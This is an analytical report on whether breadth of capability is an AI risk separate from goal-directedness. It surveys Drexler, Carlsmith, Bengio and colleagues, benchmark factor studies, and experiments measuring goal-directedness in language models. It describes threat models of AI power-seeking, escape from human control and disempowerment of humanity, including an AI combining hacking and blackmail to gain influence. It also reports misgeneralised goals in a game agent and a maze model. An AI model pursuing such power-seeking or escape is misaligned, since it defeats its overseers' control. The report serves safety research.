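# Breadth of Capability as a Source of AI Risk Apart from Goal-Directedness

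## The dispute, and what breadth of capability means

Breadth of capability is the range of tasks that an artificial intelligence (AI) system does competently. For decades that range was small. Researchers wrote one program to play chess and another to read handwriting, and neither could do the other's task. Companies now sell general-purpose models, each a single trained model that can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, arguing a case, summarising research and operating a computer. People who study the dangers of AI disagree about whether this breadth is a danger in itself.

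Some researchers think breadth of capability is a source of risk in itself. Serious harm usually takes several skills. A large theft by computer, for example, may require finding a flaw in a bank's software, writing a program that exploits it, deceiving an employee and hiding the money. A system with only one of those skills needs someone else to do the other steps, while a system with all of them can plan the whole theft and use what it learns at one step to change the others. On this view, the danger grows with the number of skills a single system has, whether the aim comes from the system or from a criminal using it.

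Others think the danger comes from training. Developers increasingly reward models for reaching some outcome at the end of a long task, which may produce systems that keep pursuing outcomes despite obstacles, including ones people put there on purpose. This report calls that tendency trained goal pursuit. On this view, a broad system without the tendency answers the question and stops. Breadth may increase the damage the tendency does, but it does not create it. Under the first view, developers should avoid combining certain skills in one model, while under the second, they should change how they train it.

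### Models, systems and training

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the program that uses them to turn an input into an output. People use a model only as part of a larger system. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, uses the phrase "AI system" only for one or more models joined to other components, such as a user interface or a content filter.

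The other components matter a lot because a language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer wraps it in a program that detects text in an agreed format, such as a request to run a command. The program runs the command, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. Companies sell systems that repeat these steps many times, and call them "agents". The actions a system can take, called its affordances, depend on its tools and permissions. One product may give a model only a search engine, while another gives the same model a firm's email, its payment system and an administrator's password. A customer can change a system's affordances in an afternoon without changing the model's weights.

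Training sets a model's weights through repeated small adjustments that improve a numerical score, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes it in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). For language models, the first score measures how well the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. A model gets better at this by learning something about the subjects of the writing, so this stage already gives it wide knowledge.

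Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards and scores the model differently. The model attempts a task, a person or a program grades the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make highly graded behavior more likely. On a long task, the model may run code, read the error message and try again a hundred times before it receives a single grade. That grade depends almost entirely on the result, not on how the model reached it, which is why people who worry that training produces goal pursuit worry especially about long tasks.

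### From many services to one general model

The dispute predates today's chatbots. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) objected to the usual picture of very advanced AI as a single mind-like agent that improves itself until nobody can keep up. He proposed a different model, comprehensive AI services. In this model, companies automate AI research and development piece by piece, which produces a growing stock of services that each do a bounded task, such as translation. One of the services develops new services. Together they can eventually do whatever a general agent could, so general intelligence is a property of the collection. Agents are one class of product, and progress does not depend on them.

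Drexler held that a developer can limit a system's purpose without limiting its knowledge. For example, a translation system that knows more about the world translates better, but it is still a translation system. He also argued that reinforcement learning need not produce a worrying kind of agent, because a trained system does not necessarily seek the rewards that shaped it. In both arguments, the danger comes more from a system's goals than from its breadth. Drexler still thought the services could do harm, for example by empowering bad actors or making dangerous agents easier to build.

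OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but large language models put a great many services into one set of weights. In 2023 he conceded that this weakened his earlier case that a single general system would be needlessly complex, though he did not think it settled the matter. He also wrote that his account adds to the concerns about agents rather than replacing them. He took the importance of those concerns for granted, and he expected that dangerous agents could emerge quite easily in a world full of AI services. His work leaves open whether many bounded uses of one broad model are as safe as many bounded models would have been.

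### Breadth as a profile of scores

A system's scores on a list of K kinds of task (s₁, s₂, …, s_K) are its profile. Its breadth is the number of those scores that are at least t, a chosen threshold for competence. A narrow system reaches the threshold on only one or a few kinds of task, however high it scores on them.

The definition depends on how one groups the tasks and how hard they are. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, imagine two agents that both average 0.625 on the same six tests. The first scores something on every test, with a variance of only 0.016 across the six, while the second fails two outright and has a variance of 0.203, so the first looks more general. But each test contains four items, and when the researchers sort the 24 items into four subject areas, the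 first agent fails everything in one area. The second does well on easy items, and its scores fall sharply as the items get harder, whatever the subject.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues address this by defining both capability and generality in terms of task difficulty. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent gets right. Its capability is the area under that curve, ∫ψ(h)dh. Its generality is greatest when the curve is a step, meaning that the agent succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and fails at every task beyond it. They compute generality as the reciprocal of the curve's spread. When they applied both measures to humans, other animals and AI systems, they found that a very specialised agent can have high capability and a weak agent can be quite general.

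This works where tasks share a common scale of difficulty. It is much harder to say whether persuading a stranger to hand over a password is more difficult than finding a flaw in an operating system, and questions about risk depend on comparisons like that one. The simple count treats all kinds of task alike, so a model that adds poetry and cookery gains as much breadth as one that adds deception and computer intrusion. The profile is therefore more useful than the total for studying risk, because it shows which skills a model combines.

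Skill, affordances and the number of copies running tend to grow along with breadth, but they are separate quantities. A system can score higher on every kind of task it already does without adding a new one. Affordances are the tools and permissions a system has, and giving a chatbot a bank account doesn't change its capability profile. Running ten thousand copies gets more work done, but each copy still has the same profile. An increase in any of these could make a system more dangerous, so a fair test of breadth has to hold them fixed. Breadth here also covers only what a system can do now, while loose talk of "general intelligence" often includes what it could learn to do with more training.

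### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The best-known scheme that treats breadth as a separate property is Aguirre's. He reads the abbreviation AGI, which normally stands for artificial general intelligence, as the overlap of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In his account, systems with one or two of these properties can remain tools, even very powerful ones. The combination of all three makes humans so effective, he argues, and would let machines replace people wholesale.

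The *Singapore Consensus* adopts the scheme and adds examples. AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, has high intelligence in its domain but neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but little intelligence or generality. A future self-driving car better than any human driver would have both autonomy and intelligence, but the risk of loss of control would be negligible because the car would have low generality. Loss of control means harm in which an AI acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. According to the document, systems with all three properties are the hardest to align or control.

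The car is the only example that tests breadth, because only it fully has the other two properties. But the car is hypothetical, and although the participants could agree on the conclusion about it, no experiment supports that conclusion. The conclusion also covers only the harm that comes from a system escaping control. A car that cannot escape anybody's control can still run people over, and a criminal can still put a bomb in it.

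The scheme's terms also fit this dispute imperfectly. Aguirre's generality includes adaptability, which is partly an ability to learn. His autonomy combines freedom from supervision with goal-directedness, the degree to which a system uses its abilities to achieve a goal, whoever set it. The lawn mower counts as autonomous because it works without supervision. A system that pursued a goal with great persistence but had to ask a person before every action would score low on autonomy, although people in the second camp would worry about it more than about the mower.

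### Four systems put to the definition

AlphaFold is a narrow system under any reasonable grouping of tasks. It does one kind of task extremely well. A scientist receives the result, and AlphaFold has no further way to act.

A chess program is just as narrow, but it is goal-directed. It compares possible moves by how well they lead toward a win against an opponent who is trying to prevent that. The glossary of the *Singapore Consensus* defines narrow intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals in a narrow domain, with chess as the example. So a system can be thoroughly goal-directed within its domain and have almost no breadth. Few people fear chess programs, which suggests that goal-directedness alone is not enough for serious harm when the goal and all the available moves lie on a board.

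The chatbot with wide knowledge and no tools is close to the reverse. It is broad, since it passes tests in law, medicine, programming and a dozen languages, but its only affordance is sending text to the user. Users can act on that text, so the chatbot can still affect the world through them, but it cannot take the second step of a plan unless somebody takes the first step for it and returns to the conversation.

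A coding model that can operate a whole computer is the hardest system to classify as broad or narrow. Its affordances are wide because a networked computer gives it access to email, shops, banks and laboratory equipment, all of which software can operate. Whether its capabilities are also broad has to be tested, for example by checking whether strangers believe the messages it writes to them. If the developer started from a language model trained on general text, the model may well be broad, and "coding model" then describes its intended use more than its range of abilities. If testing shows that it isn't broad, it is a narrow system with wide affordances. The system can also have broader capabilities than the model alone, since a good programmer can write a program for a job it cannot do itself, or call a second model over the network. Evaluators therefore have to test such a system with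 its tools attached, and the same applies to systems assembled from several specialist models.

### Why broader models are usually stronger as well

These distinctions are harder to apply to language models because few are broad but weak, or narrow but strong. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he explained the pattern by a single general factor. Scores on AI benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, show a similar pattern. According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Ilić and Gignac found in 2024 that the scores of 591 models on twelve tests had an average correlation of 0.73. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 in its collection of benchmarks. The figure is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different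 categories, such as mathematics and coding.

If twelve tests all correlated with each other at 0.73, the best single weighted sum of the scores would account for (1 + 11 × 0.73)/12, or about 75 per cent, of the total variation between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result, with one factor accounting for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) needed three components to reach about 97 per cent. The first is a weighted average of all the scores, which they call general capability; the second leans toward mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, Ruan and colleagues used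 these components to forecast performance on complex tasks outside the original seven benchmarks, and their forecasts were more accurate than those based on computing power or model size.

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows what this means for breadth. Epoch AI set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Every model m gets one number for capability, C_m, and every benchmark b gets a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, a_b. The expected score is

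score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_b (C_m − D_b))).

A fitting procedure estimates all these numbers together from the published results, so even models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared. If the formula were exactly right, a model would pass every benchmark whose difficulty was far enough below its capability. Raising C_m could then only add passes, and two models with the same C_m would pass exactly the same benchmarks. Breadth would be the same thing as strength, and no amount of data on released models could show which of the two made them dangerous.

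The formula is only approximately right, and breadth could be studied by looking at where a model's results differ from its predictions. Epoch AI also computes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In its example, a model has a general index of 155 but mathematics results that would be expected at 160. That is a noticeable difference on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart.

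The correlations may also overstate how closely capabilities are linked. General capability rises with release date and computing power, so any two benchmarks that cover models from 2019 to 2025 will rank them in much the same order. Epoch AI warns that its own figures depend on this. The samples contain only language models and leave out systems like AlphaFold, which could not take the tests. A highly specialised model that did take them might get a low index despite being very capable in its field. The correlations therefore describe the language models that companies have chosen to build, and they do not rule out strong narrow systems such as AlphaFold.

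The cause of the pattern matters more for the dispute than its exact size. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers pay for them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly alike in either world. However, a developer who wants a language model that excels at one thing could largely choose which other abilities it has in a contingent world, but in a deep world would get much of the rest as well and find it difficult to keep skills apart.

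The evidence in that analysis slightly favours the second explanation. The first component explains only about half the variance, in a more varied set of benchmarks than the earlier studies used. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, is higher for models that do well on tests of office work and computer operation, and lower for models that do well on vision and very hard mathematics. The models that score highest on it are all from Anthropic's Claude family, hence the title, and Anthropic had concentrated on that kind of work. Epoch AI does not treat this as strong evidence, and the models in the data date from 2025 and earlier. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' spending, which includes specialised data and reinforcement learning tasks for particular industries, although such training may also carry over to other tasks.

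That spending also makes the effect of breadth harder to isolate. If developers add skills one at a time through reinforcement learning, the training that broadens a model's capabilities might also make it pursue goals. Breadth would then rise with both trained goal pursuit and strength, and comparing released models could not separate the three. Researchers would have to vary one deliberately while holding the other two constant.

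## What goal-directedness means, and what would make breadth a separate risk

An experiment that varies breadth while holding goal-directedness constant needs a way to measure how fully a system uses its abilities toward a goal. People use "goal-directedness" to mean three things: pursuing a goal that someone else supplied, having goals of one's own, and reaching an outcome despite obstacles. A system can do one of these without the others, and each affects risk differently.

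### Supplied goals, goals of one's own, and obstacles

A user who asks a model to find the cheapest flight to Lisbon gives it a goal, and when the model finishes, it may have no goal until the next request. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) still counts such a system as a planning agent because it plans in pursuit of an objective once somebody gives it a task. He does not require it to have objectives between tasks.

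In the sense that matters for safety, a system has a goal of its own if it pursues something that nobody asked for. This doesn't require consciousness or anything like a human wish. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example from a video game. Researchers rewarded a program only for collecting a coin, which usually lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the end. The researchers had specified the goal correctly, but training produced a different one that happened to earn the same reward.

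A process can reach an outcome despite obstacles without having a goal. Carlsmith mentions fires, which bring about a certain kind of outcome fairly reliably without planning. He makes a similar point about nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and hard to stop from spreading, but does not work against the people cleaning it up. A planning system might work against people who try to stop it, since it could model both an obstacle and the person who put it there, and choose a way around them.

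A supplied goal can therefore cause serious trouble if the system pursues it past every obstacle. Bengio and colleagues imagine an AI that is given the goal of reducing the prevalence of deadly diseases and concludes that the best way is to eliminate all life. The example is deliberately extreme, but the AI in it has no goal except the one it was given. By contrast, a system with a strange goal of its own that stops when told to is mostly a nuisance. People who worry about trained goal pursuit need to show only that training makes models very persistent about ordinary tasks, not that models have secret ambitions.

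### Three components of agency

Bengio and colleagues define agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. An AI can be more or less of an agent, depending on its affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, which includes knowledge and reasoning. They argue that a person with locked-in syndrome, however intelligent, cannot act on the world because they have no affordances.

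This division is finer than Aguirre's, in which autonomy covers both freedom from supervision and goal-directedness. Breadth falls under intelligence, one of the three components, because Bengio and colleagues suggest, as one precaution, reducing an AI's cognitive ability by making its knowledge narrow and specialised. Their argument that agency is dangerous is therefore partly an argument that breadth is dangerous. Their work is often cited for the view that goals are the problem, and it does support that view, but their definition of agency does not cleanly separate the risk from goals from the risk from breadth.

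*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a different distinction, between cognitive capability, meaning demonstrated ability on specified tasks, and agency, which concerns how a deployed system selects and carries out actions. The same model can present different risks when it answers single prompts than when it runs in a continuing process of planning, action and feedback. The work also identifies two factors besides breadth and goals, use by many people and a critical operational role, either of which may make a system of limited ability highly consequential.

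### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith studied one possible disaster, in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. He set out three conditions a system must meet to be relevant to it.

He defines advanced capability as outperforming the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Many smaller systems working together can meet this condition, and he states that it does not require AGI, superintelligence or "human-level AI". A system could meet it by being superhuman at hacking and poor at nearly everything else.

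Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's standard case is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. The objectives need not be simple, long-term or constant, and even a system that can only answer questions may qualify. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan moves, also qualifies. A language model that writes an excellent business plan because the prompt called for one does not qualify unless it chose that text to promote some objective of its own.

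The remaining condition, strategic awareness, requires the system's models of the world to represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. Carlsmith suggests questions such as what would happen if the system had more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. The system should be able to answer them about as well as a person can, and use the same knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, does not meet this condition because it models only the board.

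Breadth of capability is not one of Carlsmith's conditions, but his definition of strategic awareness includes something close to it, since it requires models of the world that are "broad, informed, and sophisticated enough". This is breadth of knowledge, and Drexler's translation system shows that a system can know a great deal about the world and still do only one kind of job. In practice, though, a language model that understands institutions, computers and people well enough to meet this condition will probably be competent at many tasks involving them.

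The choice of tasks also affects the rest of his argument. Carlsmith reasons through six premises, from the feasibility of such systems to catastrophe. In 2021 he put the chance that all six hold by 2070 at about 5 per cent, an estimate he called highly unstable, and a year later he raised it to above 10 per cent. An essay titled *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk* observes that he leaves room for a system that is superhuman at some tasks and not others. If people build such a system, the essay argues, the chances that it seeks power in damaging ways and that this leads to disempowerment depend largely on which tasks it is superhuman at. Generality may therefore make a large difference to the probability even if the argument's definitions don't require it.

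Carlsmith's *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) revises the list of prerequisites to strategic planning, long-term motivations, and incentives that make seeking power the most rational choice for the AI. The incentives depend on how easy a takeover would be and on how well humans control their systems. Two identical models could therefore pose different levels of danger if only one is used at a company with good security.

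### Measuring goal-directedness with blocks

These accounts say what goal-directedness is without saying how much of it any model has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure it. Earlier researchers had often equated it with performance, so that a system that achieved more counted as more goal-directed. But a model can fail because it lacks the skill or because it has the skill and does not use it. Everitt and colleagues wanted a score that picks out the second kind of failure:

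goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (full-capability return − random return)

The return is the model's average score on a task. The random return is the score it would get by choosing actions at random, and the full-capability return is the score it would get if it fully used its abilities. A result of 1 means the model fully used its abilities, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative result means it did worse than chance. A result above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

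Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks in a set. Two blocks picked at random would give a 15 cm tower on average. The model would reach 18 cm if it made full use of its ability to measure blocks, but it reaches only 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 0.5. A second model is worse at measuring and would reach only 16.5 cm even with full use of its ability. If it reaches that height, it scores 1. The towers are equally tall, but the second model is twice as goal-directed on this measure because it used all of its ability.

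It is hard to find out what a model would achieve if it used its full ability. Everitt and colleagues did this by splitting each task into smaller ones and testing the model on those alone. In their simulated world, a block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement of it has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the height. For an 8 cm block that is 0.8 cm, enough to confuse two blocks of similar size. Averaging four measurements would halve the error, and averaging sixteen would halve it again. The researchers asked each model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used the average height of 10,000 simulated towers as the full-capability return.

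The two-block tower task, called Information Gathering, was one of four main tasks. In Cognitive Effort, the model received the exact heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. That requires the ability to think of different arrangements, work out their heights, and pick the best. In Plan and Execute, the model also had to build the towers by picking up and stacking blocks. On average, the simulation replaced one in five of the model's actions with a random one and added an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to one in five of its reports to the model. The Combined task included all of this and also required the model to measure the blocks.

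Everitt and colleagues ran the tasks in March and April 2025 on eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, but seemed to fall somewhat short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, by a margin too small to be certain.

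The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more. The researchers checked whether the drop came from longer inputs, which can degrade a model's performance by themselves, and found that it did not.

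The more skilled models were also not always the more goal-directed ones. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement on its own, but did no better than the others on Plan and Execute, so they got lower scores for goal-directedness. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on the building task but still scored very high, because they built about as well within the larger task as they did separately. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with exceptions among the Gemini models, when they were ranked by how far they kept rebuilding a tower that fell down and by how many measurements they took before settling on a height.

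Encouragement made only a modest difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measured abilities would have allowed.

This is the best available evidence that goal-directedness is distinct from skill, and a researcher who wanted to hold it constant while varying breadth could start from this formula. One assumption behind the formula is that models use nearly all of their ability on the small tasks. If a model holds back effort there too, the estimate of its ability will be too low and its goal-directedness score too high. Another is that the model understands how the small tasks fit together, since otherwise poor planning would look like a lack of goal-directedness. The transcripts suggest that the models nearly always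 understood this, although on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A developer may have trained a model to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring each block twenty times, and the formula would then give the model a low score for goal-directedness toward building the tower. A score of 1 doesn't mean that a model is dangerous. The block-world tasks prohibit nothing, so a model that would break a rule to get a taller tower and a model that wouldn't can both score 1. Everitt and colleagues treat excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for an AI to use unsafe means toward a longer-term goal, but their tasks could not show whether a model would use such means.

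### Later evidence from mazes

The eight models are old for the field, and several date from 2024. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but left them out because they often invented the simulation's replies instead of waiting for them. Reinforcement learning is central to how developers make reasoning models, so the study omits the systems most relevant to concerns about trained goal pursuit.

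Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested one model of that newer type, OpenAI's fairly small GPT-OSS-20B. They ran it ten times in each of 300 mazes on square grids, which were 7 to 15 squares on a side and had different amounts of wall. The model could see the whole maze and moved one square at a time. The researchers counted how often it chose a move on a shortest path to the goal. It did so less often as the mazes got bigger and had more walls. They found no significant difference when they rotated or reflected a maze, or swapped its start and goal, so the model was responding to the task rather than to the maze's particular layout.

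In some variants, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs in these mazes, compared with 75.5 per cent in identical mazes without a key. Nobody had asked the model to collect keys, so this could be a very mild case of pursuing something other than the supplied goal. It could also be habit, since keys in mazes usually matter.

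Arghal and colleagues argue that behavior alone cannot settle such questions. A model that keeps failing may lack ability rather than goal-directedness, and a model with a harmful goal might behave well because doing so is useful to it. They therefore examined the model's internal activity as well, using small programs trained to read it. They recovered a rough map of each maze, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and found that the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A move that is wrong in the real maze but right on the model's inaccurate map is an error of knowledge, so it is only weak evidence against the model's goal-directedness.

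Still, the study covers one small model in a toy world, and its accuracy figures, unlike Everitt and colleagues' formula, do not adjust for ability. These figures cannot show whether newer models are more goal-directed than those of early 2025.

### Three meanings of "independent"

People who call breadth an independent source of risk may be making any of three claims. The most modest is that breadth raises risk when goal-directedness stays the same. This claim is true if a model that is competent at more kinds of task is more likely to do serious harm than a narrower model that has the same tools and makes equally full use of its abilities. It can be true even if both models would be harmless without any goal-directedness.

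A bolder claim is that breadth is dangerous even without goal-directedness. This claim requires a weaker meaning of "no goal-directedness" than a score of 0 on Everitt and colleagues' formula, because a system that scores 0 acts as if at random and can't help anyone, including a criminal. The phrase could instead describe a system that uses its abilities to answer a question and then stops, such as Carlsmith's language model that writes a business plan without having any objective. The danger would then come mostly from misuse, in which a person supplies the harmful aim and the AI supplies the ability.

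Nielsen (2025) similarly argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any system escapes control. But his argument concerns power in general rather than breadth, so it would also apply to a narrow system that was brilliant at designing viruses.

Carlsmith doubts that systems without power-seeking goals could cause an existential catastrophe. He accepts that such systems may do a lot of harm, but argues that the harm is limited by the power they already have and that they will not resist when people step in. This argument is stronger for accidents than for misuse, since a person who supplies the aim may resist a great deal. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a user could turn a system without goals into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next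 to achieve some aim and reporting back what happened. So whether a system only answers or also acts depends partly on its users.

The last claim is that breadth can grow without goal-directedness increasing too, meaning that developers can keep adding skills to a model without also making it more persistent. This is a claim about training, and whether it is true doesn't depend on whether breadth is dangerous.

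Evidence for one of the three claims therefore does not automatically support another. An experiment in which criminals do more damage with a broad chatbot would support the bold claim about misuse, but it would not show that breadth makes loss of control more likely, because the criminals supplied all the persistence.

### Main effects and interactions

Statisticians have a standard way to describe two factors that may work separately or together. In this hypothetical example, every system is either narrow or broad and either has trained goal pursuit or lacks it, and researchers know the chance that each type of system causes a serious harm within a year. The numbers in this table are invented.

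| Invented chance of serious harm in a year | Without goal pursuit | With goal pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow system | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Broad system | 1% | 10% |

Breadth raises the risk by 0.9 percentage points in systems without goal pursuit and by 9.5 points in systems with it. The main effect of breadth is the average of the two, 5.2 points. Goal pursuit raises the risk by 0.4 points in narrow systems and by 9.0 points in broad ones, so its main effect is 4.7 points. The two factors interact, meaning that the effect of each depends on the other. Reporting only the main effects would be misleading, because 5.2 points is far from the effect of breadth in systems with or without goal pursuit.

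To decide whether the combination is worse than the separate effects would predict, one needs a rule for combining them. Write r₀ for the risk with neither factor, r_B for the risk with breadth alone and r_G for the risk with goal pursuit alone. If the effects simply add, the predicted risk with both is

r_B + r_G − r₀ = 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.4%.

If they multiply, then breadth makes harm 10 times as likely and goal pursuit makes it 5 times as likely, so the two together make it 50 times as likely:

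r_B × r_G / r₀ = 1 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 5%.

The invented figure of 10 per cent is higher than both predictions. A figure of 3 per cent would have counted as an interaction under the first rule but fallen below the second rule's prediction. People who agreed on every number could then disagree about whether the combination was especially dangerous.

Whether to add or multiply the two effects depends on how the harm happens. Adding makes sense if there are two unrelated routes to harm, for example if criminals misuse broad systems and goal pursuit separately causes accidents. Multiplying makes sense if harm requires two steps in a row, such as a system attempting an escape and the attempt succeeding. If goal pursuit made attempts 5 times as likely and breadth made each attempt 10 times as likely to succeed, the risk would be 5 per cent. It could be higher still if the two factors reinforced each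 other, for instance if a persistent system tried again with a different skill after a failed attempt.

Of the 10 percentage points of risk in a broad system that pursues goals, 0.1 are there without either factor, breadth alone adds 0.9, goal pursuit alone adds 0.4, and the other 8.6 appear only when both are present. There is no correct way to divide those 8.6 points between the two factors, just as one can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. Adding goal pursuit to a broad system raises the risk by 9.0 points, and adding breadth to a narrow system that pursues goals raises it by 9.5. Either factor can therefore be said to account for at least nine tenths of the risk, and the two shares add up to far more than the whole because both include the 8.6 points. Breadth is slightly ahead when each factor is taken alone, since the risk is 1 per cent for a broad system without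 goal pursuit and 0.5 per cent for a narrow system with it, but that comparison ignores most of the 10 per cent.

The answer also depends on which systems people observe. If every company sold only broad models, all the differences in risk between products would come from goal pursuit, and a statistical study of those products would find that breadth explained nothing. Breadth could still be harmful, but the study could not detect this because breadth did not vary. Also, nobody can say how many extra skills equal a given increase in goal-directedness, so a researcher could make either factor look more important by comparing a large change in it with a small change in the other.

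In these terms, some familiar positions are less opposed than they sound. *AI Systems of Concern* groups agent-like behavior, strategic awareness and long-range planning under the name "Property X". It argues that these traits are intrinsically dangerous, and that adding greater capabilities produces systems whose safety and control are difficult to guarantee. The first claim is about Property X alone, and the second is about its interaction with capability. Carlsmith's argument is close to a pure interaction claim, because the disaster he describes needs all three of his conditions at once. The *Singapore Consensus* also comes close to one when it says that a superb self-driving car with low generality would pose a negligible risk of loss of control. None of these works offers measurements that could fill in the table.

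The three meanings of "independent" also correspond to different parts of the table. The modest claim about breadth compares the narrow and broad rows within either column. The claim that breadth is dangerous without goal-directedness concerns only the left column. Whether breadth can grow without goal pursuit depends on whether developers can build a capable system that belongs in the bottom left cell.

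### Power over others in place of generality

*Defining dangerous AI* (2025), an article in *AI and Ethics*, argues that breadth is the wrong thing to ask about. It argues that the usual concept of AGI ignores how other agents affect what an AI can do and how it behaves. The article proposes "power-intelligence", which it defines in a simple formal model as an agent's capacity to exert influence over a class of similar environments that contain other agents. It considers an AI dangerous when the AI combines high power-intelligence with relationships that might give it an incentive to harm others. The relationships it examines include competition, dependence and complementarity.

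An example from Bengio and colleagues shows why relationships might matter. A predator cannot hunt its prey to extinction, because it needs the prey to survive. An AI that relies on people to run its power stations has a similar reason to leave those people in place, but it loses that reason if robots take over the work. This could happen without any change in the AI's skills or goals, so a benchmark that tests one model by itself would miss it.

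This is an advantage over counting skills, because a narrow system that controls a national electricity grid has much more power over people than a broad model that is competent at a thousand harmless tasks. *Defining dangerous AI* also argues that its concept is more informative for assessing existential risk than the "power-seeking" intelligence found in other work.

The new idea still includes the two older ones, goal-directedness and breadth. A system responds to incentives only if it selects actions for their results, which requires some goal-directedness. Breadth matters whenever the environments differ much from one another. One skill may be enough to dominate a trading floor, but a system that could get its way in a bank, a ministry and a software company would need to be good at persuasion, finance, law and computer intrusion, and to know when to use each.

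## The argument that combined skills make new harmful strategies possible

Skill combination, the use of several different skills in one plan whose steps depend on one another, is the main reason for thinking that breadth is dangerous in itself. For example, Bengio and colleagues, describing how an AI might gain influence over people, point out that breaking into computers could give it blackmail material or money, either of which would help it to persuade. The AI would need both skills, because it would have to break in to obtain the material and then use it to persuade people.

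The argument has four premises:

1. Some severe harms require several different skills.
2. A plan for such a harm fails if one of the skills is missing.
3. A model that has all the skills can link them into a working plan.
4. No narrow system can carry out the same plan.

If all four premises are true, a general-purpose model can carry out harmful plans that no narrow system could. This conclusion is only about what a system can do. It doesn't give a level of risk, because that also depends on whether a model or a criminal will ever try such a plan.

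### Two versions of the argument

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI's broad abilities can enable dangerous plans, for example if its goals are badly aligned with human values. A generalist may even have skills that nobody trained it for, because it can combine separate pieces of knowledge. The most advanced models are generalists, they say, because a learning system gains a great deal from exposure to many subjects, which lets it reason by analogy from one to another. Narrow systems already do better than people at predicting protein structures, playing chess and detecting cancer in medical images, and they can beat powerful general models in their own fields, but Bengio and colleagues think they are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control.

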